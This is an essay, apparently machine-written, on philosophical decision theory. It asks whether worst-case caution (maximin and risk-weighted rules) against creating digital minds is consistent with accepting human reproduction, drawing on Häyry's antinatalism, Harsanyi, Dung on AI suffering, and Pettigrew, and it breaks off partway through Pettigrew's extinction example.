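# Whether it is consistent to apply worst-case rules only to the creation of digital minds

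## The decision rules and what consistency requires

A digital mind is a conscious subject realised in a computer, whose life can go well or badly for it. One argument against ever creating such a mind is based only on the worst case. Nobody can rule out that its life would consist of terrible suffering, the argument goes, so nobody should take the chance. The same reasoning applies to human reproduction, since no parent can rule out that their child will have a life of terrible suffering. Yet a person who finds the argument decisive against digital minds may see nothing wrong with having a baby, or with taking the risk of driving it home. Unless some principle explains the difference, the person has made an exception to suit a conclusion they had already reached.

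Opposition to creating digital minds is common. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that 66% of a nationally representative sample of US adults, surveyed in late 2024, supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The figure comes without their reasons, and some of them may fear for humans more than for the machines. Beckers, in *AAAI*, raises the question of consistency more directly, arguing that humanity should not attempt to create a conscious AI because it might suffer far more than any human. Beckers also points out that people could end all risk of future human suffering by no longer having children, but assumes that this would be morally unacceptable.

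Whether the two attitudes are consistent depends on the rule used to make decisions when a bad outcome is possible. There are several such rules, and they lead to different conclusions in this kind of case.

### The rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides the standard theory of choice into three components: a number for how good each outcome is, a number for how probable it is, and a norm for combining them. The standard norm is the expected value rule. Multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest sum. (Philosophers usually write "expected utility", utility being a numerical measure of how much the chooser values an outcome. Here the values measure how well a life goes for whoever lives it.)

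*Maximin rule of choice* (Mandle 2015) defines maximin as identifying the worst possible outcome of each option and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million disaster counts exactly as much as a nearly certain one. John Rawls, the political philosopher who made the rule famous, thought it clearly unsuitable as a general guide. *A rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome* (Häyry 2004) nevertheless applies it to having children and concludes that reproduction is arguably both irrational and immoral. This is a form of antinatalism, the view that bringing new people into existence is wrong or always bad.

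Between these two lies a family of rules that the philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, calls risk-weighted expected utility. Her starting point is that two people can agree on how good every outcome is and how probable it is, and still differ over how much risk of something worse they will accept for a chance of something better. She holds that rationality leaves room for this difference, and she represents it with a risk function, r. For a gamble with two possible outcomes her formula is:

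> value of the gamble = value of the worse outcome + r(chance of the better) × (better − worse)

The chooser starts with the value of the worse outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting that improvement. The function must have r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula is the same as the expected value rule. If r(p) = p², a half chance of doing better gets a weight of only a quarter. In Buchak's example, a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth $25 to someone who has this risk function and values every dollar equally. It would be worth $50 under the expected value rule.

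Gambles with more than two outcomes work the same way, one step at a time. Take a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The chooser is sure of $1, has a ½ chance of at least $1 more, and has a ¼ chance of a further $2. With r(p) = p², the total is 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2, or about $1.38, compared with an expected value of $2. *Buchak on risk and rationality*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, explains that this counts as risk aversion because the lowest value enters the total in full, as it does under the expected value rule, while every improvement on it contributes less than it would under that rule.

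A rule is catastrophe-averse if it gives the worst outcomes more weight than the expected value rule does. Maximin is the extreme case, and Buchak's formula can reproduce it with a risk function that equals 0 for every chance short of certainty. Milder catastrophe-averse rules give remote dangers much less weight than the name suggests. Under Buchak's formula, the worst outcome receives a weight of 1 − r(chance of anything better). With r(p) = p², a catastrophe that has a 1% chance gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², which is just under 2%, and a chance of one in a million becomes roughly two in a million. This fairly cautious risk function therefore about doubles the weight of small risks, whereas maximin gives the worst possible outcome a weight of 1 however unlikely it is.

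That gap matters because people who worry about digital minds often concede that the outcome they fear is improbable. As Beckers describes the worry, the possibility of extreme suffering deserves serious consideration even if there is good reason to think it very unlikely. Doubling a very small probability will not usually be enough to support that argument. It needs either a far steeper risk function or an outcome so bad that it would dominate the sum even at its unadjusted probability.

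### One example under each rule

Suppose that a good life counts +100, a bad life counts −100, and creating nobody counts 0, and that the chance of a good life is 0.6 for a digital mind and 0.95 for a child. These numbers are invented, and nothing in the literature supplies the 0.6. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts about the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one appears. Most expected it to be roughly neutral or positive and 20% expected it to be negative, but we can't tell from a forecast about the total what share of individual lives would go well.

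| Rule | Digital mind | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = +90 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28 | −100 + 0.9025 × 200 = +80.5 |
| Maximin | −100 | −100 |

Creating nobody scores 0, so a rule allows creation when its score is positive and forbids it when its score is negative. The expected value rule allows both acts and maximin forbids both. The person with r(p) = p² may have the child but may not create the digital mind, even though their attitude to risk is the same in both columns. Rejecting digital minds while accepting children is therefore not inconsistent in itself.

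With these values, creation beats non-creation whenever r(p) is greater than ½. The chance of a good life must therefore be above 0.5 under the expected value rule and above about 0.71 under r(p) = p², while maximin requires certainty. Anyone whose threshold falls between 0.6 and 0.95 will reach the pair of verdicts that looked suspicious at the start. If the digital mind's chance rose to 0.75, someone with r(p) = p² would have to allow its creation too.

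Maximin offers no such threshold. Even if the child's chance of a good life rises to 0.9999, the entry in the table is still −100. People who argue from the bare possibility of a dreadful digital life therefore cannot reply that children have much better odds, because maximin does not depend on odds. Their best reply is to dispute the zero assigned to not having children. Beckers remarks that almost everyone would find the extinction of humanity depressing, while few would mourn the non-existence of sentient AIs. If a childless world is dreadful enough, then refusing to have children also has a bad worst case. This helps against a proposal that everyone should stop having children, but it does little for one couple deciding about one child, since their refusal will not end the species.

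### Changing the rule and changing the facts

People can be cautious because of how they value outcomes, which is an input to their decision rule, or because of the rule itself, and their choices alone may not reveal which. Buchak illustrates this with two characters who both prefer a certain $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice's caution comes from how she values the money, since she needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but his rule is cautious because he would rather be guaranteed something than risk ending up with nothing.

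Someone who rejects creating digital minds but accepts having children may likewise be applying one rule to different facts, or may be using one rule for digital minds and another for children.

The table changes the facts by varying the probability, but the severity can also vary. If the digital mind has the same 0.95 chance of a good life as the child, but its bad life counts as −10,000, its expected value is 95 − 500 = −405. The ordinary expected-value rule then forbids creating it, without any risk aversion. One could also hold, as Beckers does, that suffering matters more than happiness. If a bad life counts three times as heavily as a good one, the digital mind in the original example comes out at 60 − 120 = −60 and the child at 95 − 15 = +80. The same extra weight applies to both, and the results differ because the probabilities differ.

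A change of rule can produce different verdicts even when the facts are the same. Suppose the chance of a good life is 0.6 in both cases, with the original values. A person who uses r(p) = p² for the digital mind gets −28 and refuses to create it. If the same person uses r(p) = p for the child, the result is +20 and the child may be born. The two lives have the same possible outcomes, with the same values and probabilities, so only the treatment of risk differs. Using maximin for digital minds and expected value for children is a more extreme version of the same switch.

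Changing the decision rule needs a special defence, whereas applying the same rule to different facts needs only evidence for those facts. Someone who changes the rule has to explain why the kind of being, or the kind of act, should alter how much a bad outcome counts once its badness and probability have been included. Such an explanation may exist, but better evidence about how digital lives would go cannot provide it, because that evidence only affects the estimates of badness and probability to which the rule is applied.

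Beckers's paper makes both kinds of argument. Beckers defends having children on the ground that most people have lives worth living, and adds that an AI's suffering could be astronomically worse than a child's even if the two were equally probable. These are claims about inputs, which may be true or false. An earlier step is harder to defend. Beckers calls an outcome "certainly avoidable" if some acceptable strategy is sure to prevent it, and then contrasts AI suffering, which people can avoid by building no conscious AI, with human suffering, which they supposedly cannot avoid. People could avoid human suffering by having no children, but Beckers has already classed that strategy as unacceptable. The contrast depends on that classification, so it cannot justify treating the two cases differently.

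### Like cases and ad hoc exceptions

Consistency here means treating cases alike unless they differ in a relevant way. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a paper on legal precedent, traces this maxim back to Aristotle's time and notes that many thinkers have shown it to be empty without a criterion for which likenesses are relevant. Digital minds and children differ in countless ways, including physical makeup and ancestry, so applying the maxim to them requires such a criterion.

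A decision rule supplies part of the missing criterion for which differences between choices are relevant. Under the expected value rule, values and probabilities are relevant, and the material a mind is made of matters only if it affects one or the other. Under maximin, only the worst outcomes are relevant. To be consistent, someone who accepts a rule but treats two choices differently must show that they differ in a way that is relevant under that rule. The rule can't settle whether it should apply to every kind of choice, so a person who wants a separate rule for digital minds has to argue for that on other grounds.

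Some philosophers would resist this demand for consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* links the view of consistency as applying similar principles to similar cases with the assumption that nothing could be right or wrong without moral principles. Particularists reject that assumption, but this does little to help here, because the worst-case argument itself appeals to a principle. A person who says "do not create it, since the worst outcome would be terrible" has offered a general reason, and others may fairly ask why it does not also apply to having children.

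An exception is ad hoc if it treats cases differently without a relevant difference between them to support it. Beckers gives an example from the other side of the debate. Some people assume that an AI could have human mental properties, including intelligence and suffering, and that its intelligence could far exceed the human level. Beckers writes that limiting this second assumption to intelligence is "gratuitous" without a theory that explains why intelligence is special. The exception is unsupported, but it might still be correct, since someone could later produce the theory. Wanting an exception doesn't make it ad hoc, because a person may also have a good reason for it.

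A view can pass this test and still be wrong. Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, describes expected utility theory as a guide to being consistent, not to which ends to pursue or which beliefs to start from. One person may give a digital mind a 0.99 chance of a good life and another may give it 0.01. Both can apply the expected value rule correctly, with the first favouring creation and the second opposing it, but at least one of them is badly wrong about digital minds. An antinatalist who applies maximin to every possible birth, biological or digital, is also consistent but may be mistaken about maximin.

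Showing that someone is inconsistent also doesn't settle which attitude they should give up. A person who cannot support the exception might drop the objection to digital minds, come to doubt that having children is permissible, or keep both verdicts and look for a better argument. Both verdicts could even be right. With the numbers in the table, they are right for anyone whose risk function is r(p) = p², including someone who reached them by applying maximin to the digital mind and forgetting to apply it to the child.

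## The case for weighing every choice by probability

Few people apply maximin to their own lives, and anyone who tried would have to give up most of what they do. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying, with a very small chance of dying in a crash. Maximin compares only the worst results, death in a crash and a dull job, so it picks New York however safe the plane is and however much better the Chicago job is.

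Harsanyi adds that a follower of maximin could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married, since any of these might end in disaster. He attributes this to the rule's lack of continuity. As a disaster becomes less likely, it should influence a decision less, but under maximin it keeps its full influence until its probability reaches zero.

Harsanyi's example explicitly assumes that someone who stays in New York has no chance of dying soon from another cause. Without that assumption, death is the worst case for both jobs and maximin no longer favours either. The rule would then permit ordinary life, as a defender could point out, but it would also treat crossing a motorway blindfolded as no worse than using the footbridge. And it would stop forbidding digital minds as soon as someone described an equally terrible result of not building them, such as a plague that they would have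 helped to stop.

### Everywhere or only somewhere

People who use maximin to argue against creating digital minds face a dilemma. If they apply it to every choice, they also have to give up flying, driving and having children. Häyry accepts that conclusion about children, but most people who worry about digital minds do not. If they apply it only to digital minds, they need a reason for that limit. They can't get that reason from maximin, which only compares the worst outcomes within a single choice.

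The obvious reasons for applying maximin to digital minds but not to children all rely on something maximin leaves out. "Children usually turn out fine" is a claim about probability. "A digital mind could suffer far more than any child" is a claim about severity, which maximin uses only to rank the options within a single choice. If creating nobody counts as 0, maximin rules out creation whether the worst case is −100 or −10,000. Someone who offers either reason is already considering how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is, the same two factors that the expected value rule uses in the child's case.

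Harsanyi also argues that people's choices imply probabilities even when they decline to state them. Suppose someone must choose between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Anyone who takes the first bet acts as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. Similarly, Harsanyi thinks, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. On this view, someone who uses maximin for digital minds and expected value for children treats suffering as almost inevitable for digital minds but gives it realistic odds for children. He concedes that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when the option it picks has an expected value equal to or only slightly below the highest available.

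Harsanyi relies on postulates about rational preference to infer probabilities from choices, and he quotes two of them. The first is that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. The second is that a better prize is worth more than a worse one at the same odds. Buchak's rule satisfies both as long as r keeps rising with p, but someone who follows it can turn down a gamble without thinking the bad outcome likely. The disagreement is over the more technical postulates, which Harsanyi mentions but does not spell out.

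The flight example is not an argument against milder forms of caution either. A person with r(p) = p², which only about doubles the weight of a small risk, would still take the Chicago job. Harsanyi's cases seriously damage maximin, but a defender of the expected value rule needs a further argument to persuade this person.

### One choice or a long series

Zhao offers such an argument in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, after conceding that the usual arguments do not favour the expected value rule over risk-averse alternatives. In Zhao's example, an avalanche has trapped ten hikers. One rescue plan has a 50% chance of saving all ten and otherwise saves nobody, while the other is certain to save four. The first plan saves five people on average, but many would choose the second, and Zhao agrees that this seems permissible when we look at the choice by itself.

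Suppose that rescuers face this choice a hundred times, with independent results. The safe plan saves exactly 400 people. The risky plan saves about 500, and the chance that it saves 400 or fewer is only 2.8%. Even cautious people should find the risky plan attractive. Someone with r(p) = p² values a single risky rescue at ¼ × 10 = 2.5 lives, so they prefer the certain four. But they value a hundred risky rescues together at about 472 lives, so they prefer those to the certain 400.

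Zhao then argues that every decision belongs to a longer series, either one person's choices over a lifetime or everybody's choices together. The choices need not be similar. Over a long enough series, everyone except extraordinarily risk-averse people would prefer always taking the option with the higher expected value. If individual choices should fit the series we prefer, cautious people should follow the expected value rule too. On this view, a person who is cautious only about digital minds considers that choice in isolation but treats childbirth as part of ordinary human life.

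However, digital minds may not meet two of Zhao's conditions, which are that the risks are independent and that no single choice is so large that it outweighs the rest. The digital mind from the earlier table has a 0.6 chance of a good life and scores −28 under r(p) = p². If the lives of a hundred such minds go well or badly independently of one another, repetition reduces the risk, and together they score about +1,450. If they all run the same program in the same conditions, so that all of them flourish or all of them suffer, repetition does not reduce the risk, and the score is −2,800.

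Children's lives are mostly independent in this sense, so the argument gives a cautious person more reason to be relaxed about births than about creating a large batch of identical minds. The facts differ between the two cases, but the person's attitude to risk stays the same. Zhao also sets aside any choice that would break a moral constraint, including one against actively imposing a risk of harm on people. Anyone who says that creating a digital mind imposes such a risk on it would have to explain why parents do not impose one on a child.

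### Dung's comparison of approaches

These examples have assumed that the machine would be conscious. In practice a developer may not know whether a system would be a digital mind at all, and the philosopher Leonard Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, compares ways of deciding under that uncertainty. He proposes four desiderata for a good approach:

- Beneficence: it should reduce the risk of AI suffering as much as possible, without making other disasters more likely or giving up more of AI's benefits than necessary.
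- Action-guidance: it should tell people concretely what to do.
- Consistency with our epistemic situation: it should not rely on knowledge about AI sentience that nobody has.
- Feasibility: companies, researchers or governments should be able to carry it out.

Dung quickly rejects two approaches. Treating systems that might suffer as if they can't fails on beneficence, because a mistake could allow suffering on an enormous scale. Waiting for future science to settle whether they can suffer fails on action-guidance, because people have to decide in the meantime, and doing nothing amounts to taking the first approach.

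The precautionary approach is a more serious option. It treats an AI of uncertain sentience as capable of suffering unless there is strong evidence against this. Dung agrees with its motivation, since overlooking real suffering would usually be worse than protecting a machine that feels nothing, but he worries that it would cover too many systems. Some people, including the former Google engineer Blake Lemoine, have claimed that certain language models are sentient. If such claims are enough to make a system's sentience uncertain, the approach could forbid building these models and much of what AI researchers might build next. Its supporters could require credible evidence before applying precaution, but nobody has a good account of what would count as credible.

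Dung prefers to weight an AI's interests by the probability that it is sentient, as the expected value rule implies. If that probability is 50%, its suffering counts half as much as the same suffering in a being that is certainly sentient. Dung ranks this approach above precaution because it considers both how likely sentience is and how much suffering is at stake. It also ranks all the available actions, so if the best one, such as halting AI research, proves infeasible, it still identifies the next best.

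The discount doesn't make a bad prospect good, but it does make it easier for other benefits to outweigh the harm. Suppose that a system's life would have an expected value of −60 if it were conscious, and that the chance of its being conscious is 0.1. Its welfare then contributes −6 to the decision. A benefit to humans worth 20 would outweigh that 6, but not the full 60 that would count if the system were certain to be conscious.

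The approach needs a probability of sentience, and Dung admits that choosing one "might feel just like randomly picking a number". He guesses that most people would put current language models at 10% or lower, so the choice would not be wholly arbitrary. He proposes that a diverse panel, mostly scientific experts, discuss particular kinds of AI, estimate the probabilities and state their reasons. Others can then look for errors in those reasons and correct the estimates. Dung claims only that this would produce better guesses than individual experts would give when asked casually, not scientific knowledge of AI sentience.

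Tom McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, is more pessimistic, arguing that consciousness is so hard to study scientifically that we may never get better estimates. He suggests asking whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which researchers can investigate without settling whether it is conscious. This can help someone who follows Dung, because the probability that a system suffers is the probability that it is conscious multiplied by the probability that it has bad experiences if conscious. If researchers could show that the second probability is below 0.01, the product would be too, whatever the panel thought about consciousness. For a system that does have states that would feel bad if it were conscious, moving the panel's guess from 1% to 10% would still make its suffering count ten times as much.

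Weighing by probability can still lead to a strict prohibition. Suppose a company wants to run a million copies of a system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious, and that each copy's life would be worth −100 if it were conscious. The expected suffering is 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 100,000. The expected value rule forbids the project unless it does at least that much good elsewhere, and the same rule allows creating the child in the earlier table, whose score was +90. Dung points out that copying could be cheap enough to produce trillions of suffering minds. He accepts that his approach might therefore imply that AI research should stop altogether, even if the probability of sentience is very low.

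### When a tiny chance decides everything

The expected value rule can forbid an act because of a small probability, and this leads to the main objection to the rule. If an outcome is big enough, even an absurdly small chance of it can outweigh everything else. The best-known recent example involves digital minds. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative research. The research has a tiny chance of making it possible to run infinitely many blissful minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future. The expected value rule favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson calls this kind of verdict fanatical but defends it.

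The same problem arises in reverse with suffering. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, describes an agent who accepts a very bad outcome for certain to avoid a minuscule risk of an astronomically bad one. In an expected value calculation about digital minds, the worst case could likewise decide the matter almost as completely as it does under maximin. The calculation could also require us to create them, if a vast number of happy minds were slightly more likely than an equal number of miserable ones. The verdict would then depend on which of two tiny probabilities was larger, and no experts could tell us that with any confidence. The problem also applies to having children, since any child has some remote chance of growing up to cause or prevent suffering on that scale.

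Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason not to trust people who dismiss a 1% risk that a digital mind will suffer. They are weaker evidence about a risk of one in 10¹⁰⁰, which seems far more sensible to ignore.

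A stronger reply is that avoiding the problem creates other problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) build a chain of trades in which each step looks reasonable, and they note that a similar chain works for suffering. Fifty years of certain suffering seems better than a 99.9% chance of 500 years. That seems better than 5,000 years with a probability about 0.1% lower, and so on. After 50,000 such steps, the chain implies that fifty years of certain suffering is better than a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long period of it. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject one of the steps or deny that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

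Rejecting a step is easier if there is a limit to how bad suffering can get. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is one, because an extra year of a bad life does not seem less bad than the one before. Risk aversion doesn't help either, because under a catastrophe-averse rule a tiny chance of the terrible outcome determines the decision even sooner. The objection is therefore no reason to replace expected value with a more cautious rule.

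One could instead ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in ten million and a digital mind has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible life. If we divide that life into a hundred equally likely variants, each falls below the threshold and the whole risk is ignored. They avoid this problem by discounting the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, which does not depend on how finely the outcomes are divided.

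Even the repaired version does not cover many real decisions. Tarsney observes that these usually involve small changes to sizeable probabilities. A voter's candidate already has a fair chance of winning, and one vote raises it slightly. Likewise, if mass digital suffering had a 10% chance of happening anyway, a laboratory's decision might change that chance by one part in a billion. No threshold for negligible probabilities would exclude a 10% chance, so the laboratory would still have to decide how much a tiny change in it mattered.

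Tarsney concludes that rationality does not require us to limit the influence of tiny probabilities in every case, and suggests that people who dislike fanaticism adopt a middle position, in which they may have no settled preference between a sure good and a tiny change in the chance of something enormous. The laboratory could then go ahead or hold back without being irrational. But this freedom comes from the size of the probabilities and the stakes, so prospective parents would have it too if the same remote chances were the only reason against having a child.

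## The case for worst-case caution everywhere, including having children

Matti Häyry, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, applies worst-case reasoning to human births and accepts that it counts against having children. People who use the same reasoning only against creating digital minds have to find a step in his argument that fails for children but holds for machines.

### Häyry's argument

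*A rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome* treats the wish to have children as a mock medical condition, but the argument underneath is serious. It has three premises:

1. If a couple have no child, nobody benefits and nobody suffers harm, so for the possible child the value of this choice is zero.
2. If they have a child, its life may be good or bad, and a bad enough life is worse than never existing, so the value may be negative.
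3. It is irrational to choose an option that can realistically lead to the worst possible outcome.

Häyry concludes that having children is irrational. To show that some lives are worse than none, he cites "wrongful life" cases, in which people have sued their parents or medical providers for damages. He grants that the lawsuits may be controversial, but says at least some of these people sincerely believe they would have been better off unborn. *Liberal Utilitarianism*, a comment on Häyry's wider moral theory, defends a similar starting point. It holds that existence may be bad but non-existence cannot be, so not having children seems the morally safe option.

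The same argument applies to digital minds. No digital mind loses anything if nobody builds one, but one that is built could have a life worse than no life at all. The premise about worst outcomes is general, so it covers both children and machines.

Häyry developed his argument in response to people who claimed that parents would be irrational to allow hereditary diseases and disabilities that early genetic selection could avoid. He accused them of applying their reasoning selectively. He replied that the same logic rules out all reproduction, because even the most carefully selected embryo may grow into a person with a terrible life. Parents can eliminate that risk only by having no child.

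The accusation works only against people who defend embryo selection by pointing to the worst case. The philosopher Julian Savulescu instead argues that parents should choose the possible child who is expected to have the best life, as Häyry (2022) explains in *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?*. That principle gives parents no reason to reject the best embryo if its prospects are good. Someone who opposes digital minds because they would probably suffer can likewise consistently approve of having children.

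*From Abstinence to Assistance* uses the same connection in the opposite direction. It argues that because people will go on having children whatever antinatalists say, antinatalists' concern with harm and risk should lead them to favour selecting embryos that are likely to suffer less. By the same reasoning, someone who would prefer no digital minds but expects them anyway should support designs for minds that are less likely to suffer.

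Häyry also makes a separate moral argument, that it is wrong to cause avoidable suffering. Every human being suffers at some point, so he blames every parent who could have abstained. He also thinks parents gamble with someone else's life, even if the child turns out to be happy, because they could not guarantee that outcome. The objection about ordinary suffering does not depend on the worst case, and it may count less against creating digital minds than against having children, because it would not apply if someone could build a mind that was certain never to suffer.

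He suggests that counsellors could tell prospective parents that at least one philosopher sees nothing wrong with staying childless. He does not ask for a ban on having children. Someone who accepted his reasoning for both kinds of mind would consider creating a digital mind and having a child equally irrational, but could still want a law against digital minds and only advice for parents, because enforcing a ban on births would mean policing people's bodies and relationships.

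### The replies

In *The rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome revisited*, Häyry (2005) responds to three critics, Søren Holm, Rebecca Bennett and Sahin Aksoy. Each offers a defence of having children, but these defences are much harder to use while still condemning the creation of digital minds.

Holm (2004), in *Why it is not strongly irrational to have children*, rejects the premise about worst outcomes. According to Häyry, Holm thinks it can be rational to knowingly allow a low probability of the worst outcome, and that Häyry's argument works only if maximin is the sole criterion of rationality. If Holm is right, the mere possibility of a terrible life is not enough to rule out creating a digital mind either. An opponent of creating one would have to show that the probability of such a life is too high.

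Like Harsanyi, Magnusson (2022) argues in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism* that avoiding every risk of catastrophe would rule out much of ordinary life, including invasive surgery and intimate relationships. He adds that prospective parents can usually tell that their child is extremely unlikely to have a life worse than non-existence, because they know roughly how well people live in their society, what dangers people face there, and whether they themselves can provide for a child. He makes exceptions for a child who would be born into hopeless poverty, or who would probably develop a condition incompatible with a minimally decent life. Developers have no comparable record of digital lives, so they may not be able to tell whether such a life is unlikely for the minds they create. But this is a difference in evidence about probabilities, which maximin ignores.

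In his 2022 essay, Häyry describes maximin as minimising the probability of maximum harm. This is a different rule, because it takes account of the probability of the worst outcome. Unlike maximin, it would favour the footbridge over the motorway in the earlier example. But it still favours having no child, because that reduces the probability of a miserable child to zero, which no amount of care after the birth can do. The same is true of not building a digital mind.

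Aksoy instead holds that existence is a precondition for everything good, and that any life is better than never existing. If the worst possible life is worth +1 and having no child is worth 0, maximin requires the couple to have the child rather than forbidding it. If Aksoy's claim covers every kind of life, maximin also requires people to create digital minds. Anyone who limits the claim to humans must explain why a human life of constant agony is better than nothing while an equally painful digital life is worse. Aksoy's claim also implies that everyone who sincerely regrets having been born is mistaken, which is hard to believe.

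Bennett agrees with Häyry that most decisions to have children are irrational, but she denies that this makes them wrong. People also fall in love and dance without much rational justification, and life would be worse without such things. She thinks it is wrong to create a child who is likely to suffer more than the good in its life can make up for. Because she judges the decision by how the child's life is likely to go, her view is closer to the expected value rule than to maximin. By her standard, building a digital mind would be wrong if the mind were likely to be miserable, but not merely because the company's enthusiasm for building it was irrational.

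In 2005 Häyry restated his argument as a series of conditional claims. He argued that having children is irrational if it is irrational to deliberately allow the worst outcome, and if having children allows it. Having children does allow it if some people would genuinely prefer not to exist, and if it makes sense to compare life and non-existence only from the possible child's point of view. The last condition excludes the interests of parents and society from the comparison. The same condition would exclude from consideration any medical discoveries that digital minds might make for us.

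This restatement does not give Holm a reason to accept maximin, because Holm can reject the first condition. It is more effective against someone who has already said nobody should create a digital mind because the worst outcome would be terrible. That person has accepted the first condition, so they have to find fault with one of the others.

### Häyry's later, milder version

Häyry has since moved away from strict maximin. In *If You Must Give Them a Gift* (2024), he says his original argument was perhaps "too categorical". In *Children into this world?*, a blog post about that paper, he accepts that critics who called his attitude to risk ridiculously timid may be right, and says his conclusion does not require people to avoid every minuscule risk.

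The newer argument is for people who already worry about how climate change and environmental damage would affect a child's life. Häyry suggests that a counsellor ask them some questions. Do they think that some human lives are bad? Would they risk ordinary frustration for their child, or a much lower quality of life than people now expect? Would they accept such a risk if it were possible but not very probable, or if it were reasonably probable? They may have children if they would accept even a reasonably probable risk, and should otherwise abstain.

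He still holds himself to a stricter standard. He imagines an offer to end his consciousness while his body carries on exactly as before, so that nobody else notices or suffers. He would accept, even though his life has been relatively good. He expects most people would refuse, but for him the slightest chance of creating another person who would accept is reason enough not to have a child.

We could give the same questionnaire to someone who opposes creating digital minds. If they would accept a 5% chance of a bad life for a child, we can ask whether they would accept a 5% chance of an equally bad life for a digital mind. Someone who objects only because they think digital minds face worse odds should say yes, so a refusal would show a stricter standard for digital minds.

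Häyry also explains why we might be more cautious about creating people than about other choices. In Häyry's example, you have inherited a sealed box that you cannot open yourself. It probably contains jewellery, but it may contain explosives. If you give it to a stranger, they will open it and either become richer or be injured for life. Häyry admits that giving the box away can be rational, for example if the stranger is in dire need. But a possible child has no needs before it exists. *Procreative Generosity* states that nobody needs to come into existence, but anyone who does exist needs to avoid pain and suffering.

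This limit on worst-case caution is easier to defend than either option in the previous section's dilemma. Harsanyi's traveller may take the flight because they already exist and would lose something by turning down the Chicago job, whereas a person who is never created loses nothing. Someone could therefore be extremely cautious about creating minds and still lead a normal life. But they would have to be as cautious about having children as about creating digital minds, since neither has any needs before it exists.

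Once we draw the boundary this way, we no longer need maximin. Suppose a good life counts for nothing as a reason to create someone, while a bad life still counts −100. With the probabilities from the earlier table, the expected value is −5 for the child and −40 for the digital mind, so the ordinary expected value rule forbids creating either unless other people benefit. If each brings others benefits worth 20, the totals become +15 for the child and −20 for the digital mind, and the same rule gives the familiar verdicts, permitting the child and forbidding the digital mind. Häyry would object to the +15. If a person says their life is not worth living, he does not think their parents can properly answer that it brought the parents joy.

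Other antinatalists also try to argue from risk without maximin. Vance, in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, holds that every birth in the actual world imposes an unjustifiably high risk of severe harm, even if the child's life turns out to be worth living. Because this argument depends on how high the risk is, it could rule out having children but permit creating a digital mind that faced much less danger. Magnusson considers a principle that depends less on probabilities. It forbids imposing any risk of catastrophic harm on people without their consent, unless this is necessary to advance their own essential interests. Surgeons may therefore perform a dangerous operation to save an unconscious patient, but nobody may, without good reason, press a button that has a one-in-ten-billion chance of giving a stranger a major electric shock.

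Magnusson thinks this is the only one of the three risk arguments he examines that might succeed. It applies equally to children and digital minds, because neither has essential interests that would go unmet if nobody created them. But read strictly, it also seems to forbid driving past a pedestrian, since the drive puts the pedestrian at slight risk and does nothing for their essential interests. Relaxing the principle enough to allow ordinary driving might also allow ordinary births.

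### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Moderate caution can also lead to conclusions most people reject. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) shows that moderate risk aversion can favour human extinction. His target is longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to give humanity a long future and to make that future good. Longtermists usually argue that doing so has a higher expected value than helping people alive now.

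Pettigrew imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure:

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
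| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The long futures each contain ten billion people at a time for a billion years. Pettigrew assumes that the happy long future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, which is generous to longtermists. A donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion.

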